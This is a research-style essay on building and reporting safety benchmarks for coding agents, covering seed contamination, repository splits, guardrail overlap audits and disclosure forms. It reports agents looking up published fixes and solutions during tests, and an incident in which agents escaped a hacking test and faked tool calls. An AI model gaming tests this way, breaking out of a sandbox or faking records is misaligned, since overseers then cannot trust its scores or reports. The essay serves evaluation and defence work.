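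A considerable gap remained even for ordinary work. When the auditor recreated tasks from 50 real Claude Code sessions, neither method alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues obtained near-chance results with older models and a different setup, so their results may not hold for current models.

### Comparing six kinds of seed

The experiments don't indicate that a test needs material familiar to the model to be realistic, so greater realism need not mean greater exposure to contamination. Real prompts and tools improved realism even without a real repository, and tasks taken from private sessions were hard to distinguish from real use. Real code added little when the scenario was implausible.

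In the table, "measured" means an experiment supports at least part of the cell. The exposure results come from coding tests, and all other cells are judgments.

| Seed | Exposure | Realism | Replicability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous public | Measured: high. Models showed prior knowledge of more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks | Measured: a library that included Matplotlib raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% | High, if the builder records the exact version | Low |
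| Obscure public | Measured: uneven. Some models reproduced large parts of less famous projects | Measured: realism ratings rose with pgspot in two of four reward-hacking pairs | High while the repository stays online | Moderate, because each seed needs a recall test |
| Recent public | Measured: usually low, but 12% to 14% of one set of new repositories looked memorized | Measured: continued sessions scored 42%, and the originals 43% | High, but the seeds soon become too old for new models | Moderate and recurring |
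| Private | Probably lowest before the first run | Measured: older models rarely recognized recreated versions of private tasks | Low, because outsiders usually can't get the material | High |
| Rewritten | Measured indirectly: agents worked harder on disguised repositories | Unknown. Strange names might look artificial | High, if the builder publishes the code and settings | Measured: 2.4 to 3.6 times as much input for the agent, plus the cost of checking |
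| Invented | Low for the project, though the model may know the incident or type of hazard behind it | Measured: 4.6% and 29% with two different judges | High with fixed files, lower if a model simulates the environment | Low, but much higher with critique refinement |

The figures for famous and rewritten repositories come from Chen and colleagues, who measured recall and coding performance but not realism. Nobody appears to have compared all six kinds of seed with the same target, hazard and judge. A builder can therefore use the table to choose which kinds to try, but not to rank them.

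Low exposure conflicts more sharply with replicability. Ahlqvist and colleagues published the 20 public chats they used as real examples, but not the Claude Code sessions that research fellows had donated for internal use, so outsiders can repeat only part of the realism measurement with the same data. Rewritten repositories could reduce this conflict, since others can download the original and apply the same changes. Their realism is therefore the most useful thing to measure next, and a builder could start by asking a judge to compare original and rewritten versions of the same session.

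### Choosing seeds for a particular test

A public leaderboard needs scenarios that anyone can run and that allow a fair comparison between models from different developers. Famous repositories are available to everyone, but they don't allow a fair comparison because one model may have learned far more of them than another. Recent public seeds from new projects are a better choice, provided the organizers run recall tests and replace the seeds regularly. A leaderboard built on famous repositories should at least report separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar seeds.

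The main aim of a pre-release audit is to predict how the model will behave in use. Private sessions suit this best, and recent public sessions are the alternative. The target should run in the coding tool that its users will have. The developer can search its own training data for each seed instead of relying on recall tests, and it may also have real user traffic. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI in which a new model continues anonymized conversations with users, and report that the model showed awareness of being tested at close to the rate in normal traffic. Outside auditors can't repeat this without the company's data, so they need confidential access or their own sessions.

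Famous repositories are useful for studying how familiarity affects safety because models are already familiar with them. The researcher should compare the original and rewritten versions, use recent seeds as a control, and measure the realism win rate of both versions with the transcripts shown in both orders. If the rewritten version looks less realistic and the agent behaves more safely in it, the agent may have recognized the test. If both versions look equally realistic, a difference in safety that appears only on old seeds is better evidence that familiarity caused it.

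## Familiar and repeated seeds in safety training data

Builders also use risky scenarios to train agents. In one common method, a stronger "teacher" model attempts each scenario, and a "student" model trains on the successful trajectories, which are records of the agent's actions and the tool results. If the teacher is already familiar with a scenario's repository, the student may learn habits that only work with that familiarity. Training on many scenarios from one repository also makes the student familiar with it, which can affect any later test that uses that repository.

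Suppose the builder in the running example writes 1,000 training scenarios, ten from each of 100 repositories. Each scenario again contains a bug and a colleague's credential.

### Learning to skip the files

A teacher model that has memorized the public fix may never open the credential file, and the builder then labels the run safe. A student trained on many such runs may learn to edit first and read little. In a company's private repository, it would have no memorized fix to apply, and it might also miss a note about which account it is allowed to use.

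This effect on safety is an inference, but an experiment with coding agents shows a similar effect. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) created 50,137 coding tasks by putting bugs into 128 real repositories. On 600 of the tasks, they gave the teacher model either an ordinary bug report written by a model or the code and output of a test that the bug breaks. The teacher solved 328 tasks with the report and 390 with the test. They then trained one student model on 259 successful runs of each kind.

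On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the student trained with bug reports tried to reproduce the bug in 379 runs. The student trained with leaked tests did so in only 127, although SWE-bench hides its tests from the model. It had learned to skip a check that its teacher hadn't needed. But the teacher got its extra information from the prompt rather than from memory, so the experiment doesn't show that remembered facts have the same effect.

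The change was barely visible in the students' scores. They solved 7.7% and 7.3% of the tasks, with margins of error of 1.5 and 1.9 points. Keeping only successful runs doesn't filter out the shortcut, because the shortcut made the teacher succeed more often.

A builder can look for remembered facts by flagging any run in which the agent uses a file name, function or setting before it appears in the prompt or a tool result. Some of the flagged names will be good guesses, such as a folder named "tests", so a person should check a sample. The builder could also run the teacher on disguised copies of the repositories.

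To measure the effect on safety, the builder could train one student on the teacher's runs in familiar repositories and another on its runs in disguised copies of them, then test both students on scenarios in private repositories. If the first student reads fewer of the project's instructions and misuses the credential more often, the teacher's familiarity is a likely cause.

### When a few repositories dominate

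Builders of training sets often favor popular repositories. Yang and colleagues started with the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages and dropped those with fewer than 1,000 GitHub stars. The data-analysis library pandas alone supplied 2,277 of their tasks.

A small fraction of the repositories can supply most of the tasks, even in a set that looks varied. *SWE-Dev* (2025) describes 38,000 training tasks from 4,413 repositories, more than 4,000 of which contribute fewer than five tasks each. Those repositories account for at most about 17,700 tasks, so at least 20,000, more than half, must come from the remaining 400 or so.

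In safety training, this could tie safe behavior to one project's conventions, though that is also an inference. If the dominant project stores its secrets in .env files, the student may learn to leave those files alone without learning the general rule about other people's credentials. It might then use a colleague's password that it finds in settings.yaml.

Yang and colleagues measured how training on more repositories affects coding ability. They trained student models on 700 runs from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories, so each doubling added about the same amount. Safe behavior may not improve in the same way.

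### Why a random split fails

Suppose the builder holds out 200 of the 1,000 scenarios at random as a test set. The chance that a repository's ten scenarios all stay in the training set is about 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and the chance that all ten land in the test set is about 0.2¹⁰, or one in ten million. So about 89 of the 100 repositories will appear in both the training set and the test set.

| | Random split | Split by repository |
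|---|---|---|
| Training scenarios | 800 | 800 |
| Test scenarios | 200 | 200 |
| Repositories in the test | about 89 | 20 |
| Repositories on both sides | about 89 | 0 |
| Test scenarios whose repository is also in training | practically all 200 | 0 |

For each test scenario, the training set contains, on average, about seven of the nine other scenarios from the same repository. The student may have seen the same folders and contributor's guide seven times, and perhaps the same hiding place for the credential. A high score would show that it behaves safely in repositories it has trained on, but not that it would do so in new ones.

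Splitting by repository makes the result less precise. If results within a repository have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, 200 scenarios from 20 repositories carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. At a safety score of 80%, the margin of error grows from 5.5 to 7.6 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that training on a repository can raise a model's coding score on different tasks from the same repository. They trained a student model on 700 runs in a pre-2022 version of SymPy, a mathematics library. It solved 21.2% of later SymPy tasks, compared with 13.6% for a student trained on 700 runs from 100 repositories. Adding the SymPy runs to a stronger student's training raised its score from 33.3% to 42.4%. The test had only 22 tasks, so chance could explain both gains.

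Safety classifiers provide stronger evidence. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train simple classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. With random splits, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the chance of scoring a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For three other models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

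The gap may exist partly because the classifiers learned to recognize the datasets. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. But holding out a dataset can also remove the only examples of a certain kind of attack, which makes the test harder for other reasons. Fomin tried seven standard methods to close the gap, and none worked. These experiments measured classifiers and whole datasets, so the size of the effect for agents and repositories is unknown.

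### What coding-agent training sets exclude

Some coding-agent training sets already exclude benchmark repositories. Yang and colleagues left all 12 SWE-bench repositories out of their main set and trained on one of the 12, SymPy, only in a separate experiment. *SWE-Next* (2026) started with 3,971 Python repositories, none of them in SWE-bench, and ended up with 2,308 tasks.

*daVinci-Env* (2026) describes a weaker rule for OpenSWE, a set of 45,300 tasks from 12,800 repositories. The rule excludes tasks that also appear in SWE-bench Verified or SWE-rebench. It does not exclude other tasks from the same repository, such as Django, so a model could still train on a repository used in the test.

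Combining training sets can bring back an excluded repository or over-represent one that appears in several sets. *SWE-Master* (2026), for example, draws on four collections of coding tasks. Builders should reapply exclusions and per-repository limits after merging.

SWE-smith excludes SWE-bench's 12 repositories, which protects only SWE-bench from contamination. Pandas is not one of the 12, so a safety benchmark with scenarios from pandas would share a seed with the training data of every model trained on the full SWE-smith set. Builders of safety benchmarks should therefore compare their seeds with the repository lists of public training sets, including those meant only for coding.

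### What two overlap audits found

A guardrail is a separate model that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or planned actions for danger. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) trained one on Russian and English text. In testing, the guardrail caught all but four of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions.

After training, they searched the training data for matching text and found that at least 27.1% of this test set, about 1,200 items, overlapped with it. They had used the test set's upstream repository as a training source and also turned some of its rows into obfuscated training examples.

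The search measured an overlap of only 0.07%, or about three items, for an English translation of the same 4,417-item test set. The search compares runs of words within one language, so it can't match an English sentence to its Russian original. The low figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the model had trained on the same attacks.

Even the Russian figure is a minimum, since the search can miss obfuscated copies. Removing the overlapping items changed the detection rate by less than 0.1 points, but the whole set had only four misses, so the rate could hardly have changed more. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle whether contamination affected the result. The remaining items come from the same source, and the model has still trained on it. A fairer check would be to retrain the model without the upstream repository and rerun the test.

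The guardrail caught 88% of the attacks in English, 12 percentage points less than in Russian. Exposure to the Russian source could explain the gap, but so could differences in language or translation. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guardrail of the same size, had a 16-point gap in the same direction.

In another test set, S-Eval, 10% of the items overlapped with the training data. All of them belonged to one category of jailbreaks, in which standard wording surrounds a harmful request, and the training data contained that wording verbatim. The guardrail caught 99.6% of this category, and excluding the category lowered the detection rate on S-Eval from 80.6% to 78.4%. A builder should therefore treat a reused attack template as a source too, even when the request inside it is new.

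*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no long overlaps in its audit of Tri-Guard, a guardrail that checks an agent's plan before each action and tells the agent to proceed, revise the plan or refuse. Tri-Guard was trained on 5,288 tasks that GPT-5.4 adapted for agents from four other safety benchmarks. On Agent Security Bench and AgentHarm, adding Tri-Guard reduced the average attack success rate from 74.45% to 10.42%.

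The audit looked for runs of words from the two test benchmarks in the training data. Short runs matched, as one would expect from ordinary English, but the overlap was 0% for runs of 10 and 13 words. This is good evidence that the training data contains no word-for-word copies of the tested material. Sun and colleagues also conclude that their results reflect generalization rather than memorization, but the audit can't establish that.

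If a model rewrites a 100-word task by changing every tenth word, 90 words stay the same but no ten consecutive words do, so the measured overlap is 0%. The audit would also miss a translation, or two differently worded tasks based on the same public attack. It does not cover the pretraining data of Tri-Guard's base model, Qwen3.5-9B, which may include both benchmarks. It compared task texts and tool descriptions but not the injection templates, the kind of material that overlapped in S-Eval.

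Looser searches can catch paraphrases, but they also produce false alarms. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, compared four methods on cybersecurity benchmarks. An embedding search compares texts by meaning, and in the last method a language model also checks the matches. The table shows the share of each benchmark that each method flagged:

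| Method | CTIBench-RCM in Primus-Reasoning | CyberMetric-500 in Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 83.1% | 0% |
| Shared runs of words | 78.8% | 0% |
| Embedding search | 91.5% | 33.2% |
| Embedding search with a model's check | 74.9% | 2.2% |

The Primus-Reasoning report states that the dataset was built from CTIBench tasks, so all four methods correctly found the overlap. Alpaca is a general training set with very little security material, and most of its 33.2% overlap is probably a false alarm caused by shared vocabulary.

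Builders can test their search by planting copies of test items in the training data and counting how many it finds. Oblakov and colleagues did this with exact copies and copies shortened by 20%. Planting paraphrases and translations as well would show what the search misses.

### Splitting and capping by source

A record of where each item came from is more reliable than a search for matching text afterwards. For the 1,000 training scenarios, the builder could proceed as follows:

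1. Record each item's source, including the original repository or page, the version, any dataset it passed through and the attack template. For a translation or rewrite, also record the item it came from.
2. Merge forks, mirrors and other copies into one source group. GitHub's fork links will find some of them, and a measure of shared code such as 12-gram containment can find others.
3. Assign each whole group to training, development or test. Every translation, rewrite and trajectory stays with its group.
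4. Set a maximum number of items per group.
5. Test the finished model on source groups that played no part in training or development.

Merging requires some judgment because unrelated projects often share license texts and bundled libraries. If the builder counts those as evidence of copying, most repositories could end up in one group. Oblakov and colleagues had a similar problem when they removed training rows that resembled their test sets. An early rule based on runs of four characters deleted 92% to 96% of the candidate rows, so they replaced it.

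The groups should also account for the hazard. If every scenario hides the credential in the same kind of file with the same warning, splitting by repository still leaves that pattern in both the training and test sets. The builder can reserve some hiding places and warning wordings for the test set, and report separate scores for new repositories with known hazards and those with new hazards.

Lim and Neo used a cap in their continuation audits, which were built on the SWE-Chat dataset. The version they used had 5,851 coding sessions from 205 repositories, and 716 sessions met their criteria. Without the cap, a random sample of 100 would have contained about 31 sessions from a single repository, entireio/cli. According to *SWE-chat* (2026), the sessions come from developers who turned on public logging in Entire.io's command-line tool, so entireio/cli is apparently the code for that tool.

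Lim and Neo instead took one session from each repository in turn, up to four per repository, so none of the 41 repositories in their sample supplies more than 4% of the sessions. They also required each session to have at least six turns, to leave room for a continuation.

The effective number of sources is a useful measure of this improvement. If pᵢ is the share of items from source i, then:

effective number = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

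This measure is 100 for 100 equally represented repositories. If 31 of 100 sessions come from one repository, it can't exceed 9.7, even if the other 69 all come from different repositories. In Lim and Neo's balanced sample, it is at least 30.

A cap on sessions per repository makes the dataset smaller. Lim and Neo visited every eligible repository before returning to any, so the 41 repositories are probably all that were eligible. A cap of four sessions per repository would then allow at most 164 sessions, which is enough for an audit but may be too few for training. The builder could raise the cap, or keep all the sessions and give those from large repositories less weight in training. The current SWE-chat release, with almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, would also allow a larger balanced set.

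A cap per repository doesn't limit repeated runs of the same scenario. Yang and colleagues kept at most three successful runs per task, because tasks that the teacher solved repeatedly made the student worse. They describe these tasks as easier, but didn't test whether some may have been easy because the teacher had memorized them.

A final test dataset can have a new name and still share sources with the training data. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) uses five test datasets separate from the nine in training, and shows how much their wording differs overall. This design is much better than a random split, but the comparison of wording wouldn't reveal a few items with a shared origin, so the builder still needs to trace each dataset back to its sources.

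Testing on new material can reveal failures that testing on the development data missed. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian dialogues and used them only once, after finishing their guardrail model. The guardrail wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies (56%), compared with 4% in their main Russian development set. The new replies were mostly role-play, so the type of text could explain much of the difference. A final test should therefore include several kinds of material.

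If a single test set of 20 repositories is too small, the builder can divide the 100 repositories into five groups of 20, train five students, each with a different group left out, and test each student on the group it didn't train on. Together, the five tests cover all 1,000 scenarios. This takes five times as much training and evaluates the training method rather than one finished model.

A repository that is absent from the safety training data may still be familiar to the student from pretraining. The builder should run recall tests on the student before safety training, and include private or recent repositories in the final test. If the student improves on well-known repositories outside the safety training data but not on unfamiliar ones, the safe behavior it learned may depend on knowing the code.

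## Preventing lookups during a run and reporting the score

A model that never trained on a repository can still learn about it during the test, either from files in the test environment or from the web. Evaluators can remove those files and block web access, but only they know whether they did. Anyone who reports a safety score should therefore describe both the seeds and how the test was run.

### How agents find the answer while working

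CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own agent tests in 2025 and found several cases of agents looking up answers. It had run 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install the software they needed. In two tasks, OpenAI's o3 found a newer version of the project and read how the developers had fixed the bug. Its methods included downloading the code from GitHub and installing the latest release through Python's package manager.

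The test machine's copy of the project's version history still contained later changes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 searched it. In one case it found a later edit to the tests for the bug it was fixing, but CAISI saw no case where it read the fix itself.

CAISI also used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. Competitors had posted solutions to many of them online. GPT-5 succeeded in three runs by finding a posted solution, and o3 did so in one run. CAISI staff confirmed each case, but the search for such cases may have missed others. The counts are small, and they come from capability tests of 2025 models.

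In the running example, an agent that finds the public fix on GitHub has less reason to use the colleague's credential, just as if it had remembered the fix. The version history could also reveal the hazard by showing that someone added the credential file last. Nobody appears to have measured how either kind of lookup changes a safety score.

### Search results that contain the test or its source

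In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on three question-answering benchmarks. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address. This happened on about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In one case, the agent found the published answer and chose it over its own calculation.

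Contaminated questions might be easier, so Han and colleagues ran the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the overall Humanity's Last Exam score is about half a point (0.034 × 15). The effect could be larger, since the check missed copies on other sites. It also depends on the search tool, as agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

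Restricting access to the original dataset had not prevented this. Other people had uploaded unrestricted copies, and some had cut out the canary string.

When a safety benchmark keeps its scenarios secret, the agent is more likely to find the seed than the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage: search results that name the benchmark, pages that supply the context of a question, and pages with both the question and its answer. The second level includes finding the article someone used to write the question. An agent in the running example does the equivalent when it opens a repository's GitHub page. Checking the agent's search results for the scenario's text would miss this, so the builder should also check for the project's name and address.

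### Blocking lookups and checking for any that remain

Builders should first delete each repository's version history and start a new one, as Raghavendra and colleagues did for every repository in SWE Atlas, so that the agent sees only the current code. Deleting later changes from the main branch alone isn't enough, because other branches and release tags may still contain them. Adding the credential before starting the new history also keeps it from showing up there as a late addition. Builders should also look for solution files and check the installed packages for newer copies of the project.

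The next step is to restrict the network. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a policy of running coding tests fully offline, while cyber tests may install packages and use a list of approved websites. If the seed is itself a published package, an agent that can install packages could download the fixed version, so it is safer to install everything beforehand.

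A closed model needs a connection to its provider, but the agent's commands don't. The builder can run the software that calls the model outside the sandbox, or let the sandbox connect only to the provider's address. The builder also has to switch off any search tool that runs on the provider's servers, since blocking the sandbox's network doesn't block that tool. If a scenario needs a website or a database, the builder can run a local copy.

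When evaluators can't block the internet, they should at least record its use. The setup for SWE Atlas required internet access, so Raghavendra and colleagues checked the agents' tool calls for lookups. They found that two OpenAI models had searched GitHub's file server in 4 of 210 trials, and all 4 failed. They still recommend running future versions offline.

Finally, someone has to read the transcripts. CAISI had too many to read by hand, so it used several language models as reviewers and had people check what they flagged. It found that:

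- Reviewers should flag too much at first, because people can discard false alarms but won't see what the reviewers missed.
- Reviewers make fewer mistakes when they have the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating.
- Disagreements between reviewers help to identify unclear rules.

For the running example, the reviewers would need the public fix and a list of suspicious actions, such as reading old commits or downloading the project.

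CAISI also recommends telling the agent exactly what it may not look up. Angulo and colleagues don't count such instructions as a control, because they work only if the system under test obeys them. Both positions are reasonable, since a clear rule makes it easier to judge a lookup, but the builder still needs to block lookups.

CAISI suggests discarding runs that break the rules or marking them as failures. For a safety score, it would be better to close the gap that allowed the lookup, repeat the run and report how many lookups occurred. If lookups were marked as unsafe, the score would count them together with misuse of the credential.

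A transcript can also be wrong. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a hacking test escaped through a flaw in the server that supplied software packages. Independent investigators estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they had contained deliberately faked tool calls. This is a good reason to keep a network log that the agent can't reach, although one incident doesn't show how common such faking is.

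### Why a benchmark's author cannot certify someone else's run

Suppose the builder gives the same 200 scenarios to two companies. One runs them offline, and the other leaves the internet on and never reads the transcripts. Only the first company can rule out most lookups. The builder can specify the right settings but can't know whether either company used them.

For this reason, Angulo and colleagues argue that the record of lookups should accompany each published score, not the benchmark. They treat the four types of contamination that arise in training as assessable once, at release. One assessment is not enough for seeds that are still changing, because the next model may train on a fix that was not in the current model's training data. The builder should therefore name the models that the statement about familiarity covers.

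Benchmark authors can make runs easier to compare by stating whether agents should have internet access. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified had no clear rule, so CAISI learned from others' published transcripts that they were running the benchmark offline while CAISI ran it online.

### A disclosure form with four fields

Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each score:

| Field | What the evaluator enters |
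|---|---|
| Strata | Scores for subgroups of the test, with their sizes and intervals |
| Elicitation budget | The software that ran the model, its version, the computing allowed, the number of attempts and how they were combined |
| Contamination controls | For each of the five types: controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable |
| Regeneration | Whether others can generate fresh items by a published procedure |

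An evaluator who enters "unknown" should give one of three reasons: nobody outside the developer could know, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. The reason matters because outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data, but evaluators can always read their own transcripts. Without the "unknown" option, an honest evaluator might leave the field blank, and readers couldn't tell whether the answer was unknown or the evaluator never considered the question.

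The form records claims but doesn't verify them. Angulo and colleagues warn that it could become a ritual in which people write "controlled" without evidence. Yet their own sample record marks lookups as controlled because the network was off and someone had reviewed the transcripts. Nobody had monitored whether the agent broke out of the test environment, so under the paper's own rule the entry should be "unknown".

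### What the audit found

Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents (12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports) to see how much evaluators already disclose. Of the 38 documents that qualified, only 13% fully reported the elicitation budget, 39% gave scores for subgroups, and none addressed all five types of contamination. None fully reported whether the source material was public, and only 11% mentioned the issue.

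The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document, so these rates don't count disclosures about other tests in the same document. Rates for safety scores may also differ.

The two coders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two people agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Angulo and colleagues used a version that counts near misses as partial agreement. Across the eight items the coders judged, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder judged five documents a second time, the kappa between the two attempts was 0.84.

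Some kappa values are low because the disclosures are rare. If two coders each marked a random 90% of documents "absent", they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). On source material, the actual coders agreed on 79% of documents but had a kappa of 0.00, because almost every answer was "absent". We therefore don't know whether they would agree about documents that do discuss their sources.

The coders agreed about lookups on only 55% of documents, and rarity doesn't explain the disagreement. Ten of their 18 disputes were about whether the question applied. For example, one coder marked it "not applicable" for several agents that clearly had access to a repository.

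This result counts less against the form than it may seem to, because the coders had to infer the details of a test from documents written for other purposes, while an evaluator who fills in the form already knows them. But evaluators must still decide which questions apply, and they could disagree about that too. Angulo and colleagues have since added a decision rule to the form, but nobody has tested the rule. Until someone does, evaluators should write down the facts behind each entry. "Network off, history removed, all transcripts read" is more useful than "controlled", because readers can apply their own standard.

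The disagreement also makes some of the audit's rates uncertain. The share of documents with subgroup scores could be from 14% to 51%, depending on whose answers one accepts.

### Anthropic's screen for memorized problems

In a footnote to *Claude Opus 4.7*, its release announcement for the model, Anthropic reports that its memorization screens flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. It says the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 "holds" when problems that showed signs of memorization are excluded. Anthropic doesn't state in the announcement how many problems the screens flagged, how the screens work or what the models scored on the flagged and unflagged problems.

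The footnote describes only what happened to the lead when Anthropic left out the flagged problems. It doesn't support Raghavendra and colleagues' claim that Anthropic excluded those problems from its headline scores. A stable lead is useful evidence that memorization doesn't explain the improvement, but both models' scores could still be too high.

Excluding flagged items gives a single, simple score but can introduce its own bias. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and a screen flags 20 of those solutions because they closely match the public fix. Without those tasks, the score is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If the model had worked out all 20 by itself, perhaps because each bug had only one sensible fix, the exclusion would wrongly lower its score from 60% to 50%. A recall test separate from the task avoids this problem because whether a task is flagged doesn't depend on whether the model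 solved it.

Two models may also have different flagged items, so excluding only each model's own flagged items would compare them on different tests. It is fairer to exclude every item flagged for either model from both scores.

It is usually better to report separate scores for flagged and unflagged items as well as the total, so readers can see how much the flagged items change the result. This is especially useful for safety benchmarks, where familiarity could raise or lower the score. As with famous and obscure repositories, a gap between the groups may have causes other than familiarity.

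### A report for the 200 scenarios

With invented results and one scenario per repository, a report for the running example could start with this table:

| Seed label | Scenarios | Safety score (95% interval) | Opened the credential file | Misused the credential after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90 | 90% (82–95%) | 30 of 90 | 9 of 30 |
| Not shown to be familiar | 70 | 70% (58–79%) | 60 of 70 | 21 of 60 |
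| Unknown | 40 | 80% (65–90%) | 26 of 40 | 8 of 26 |
| All | 200 | 81% (75–86%) | 116 of 200 | 38 of 116 |

The rest of the report describes the run:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and model | October 5, 2026; exact model version named |
| Detection method | 40 recall questions per repository, with 9 or more correct answers counted as familiar. Expected to miss about 11% of known repositories. |
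| Unknown seeds | 40 of 200 (20%), because the builder could not write enough questions |
| Elicitation budget | Named coding tool and version, limit of 100 steps, one attempt per scenario |
| Direct contamination | Controlled: scenarios unpublished, and no provider had processed them before this run |
| Derivative contamination | Not controlled: all seeds are public |
| Temporal contamination | Unknown: outsiders can't verify the training cutoff |
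| Distributional contamination | Unknown: nobody tested variations of the hazard |
| Acquired contamination | Controlled: version history replaced and all transcripts read. The network was off except for calls to the model, and an outside log showed two blocked attempts to reach GitHub. |
| Regeneration | No generator published; scores not comparable after April 2027 |

The gap between the first two groups is 20 points, with a margin of about 12. The 40 unknown seeds make little difference, since the gap would be 17 points if all of them were familiar and 16 if none were.

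Most of the gap arises because the agent opened the credential file in 33% of familiar scenarios but in 86% of those not shown to be familiar. Once it had opened the file, it misused the credential at similar rates, 30% and 35% respectively. A company that wants to use the agent on its own private code should therefore pay more attention to the 70% score for scenarios not shown to be familiar than to the overall 81%, unless its repositories make such files unusually hard to find.
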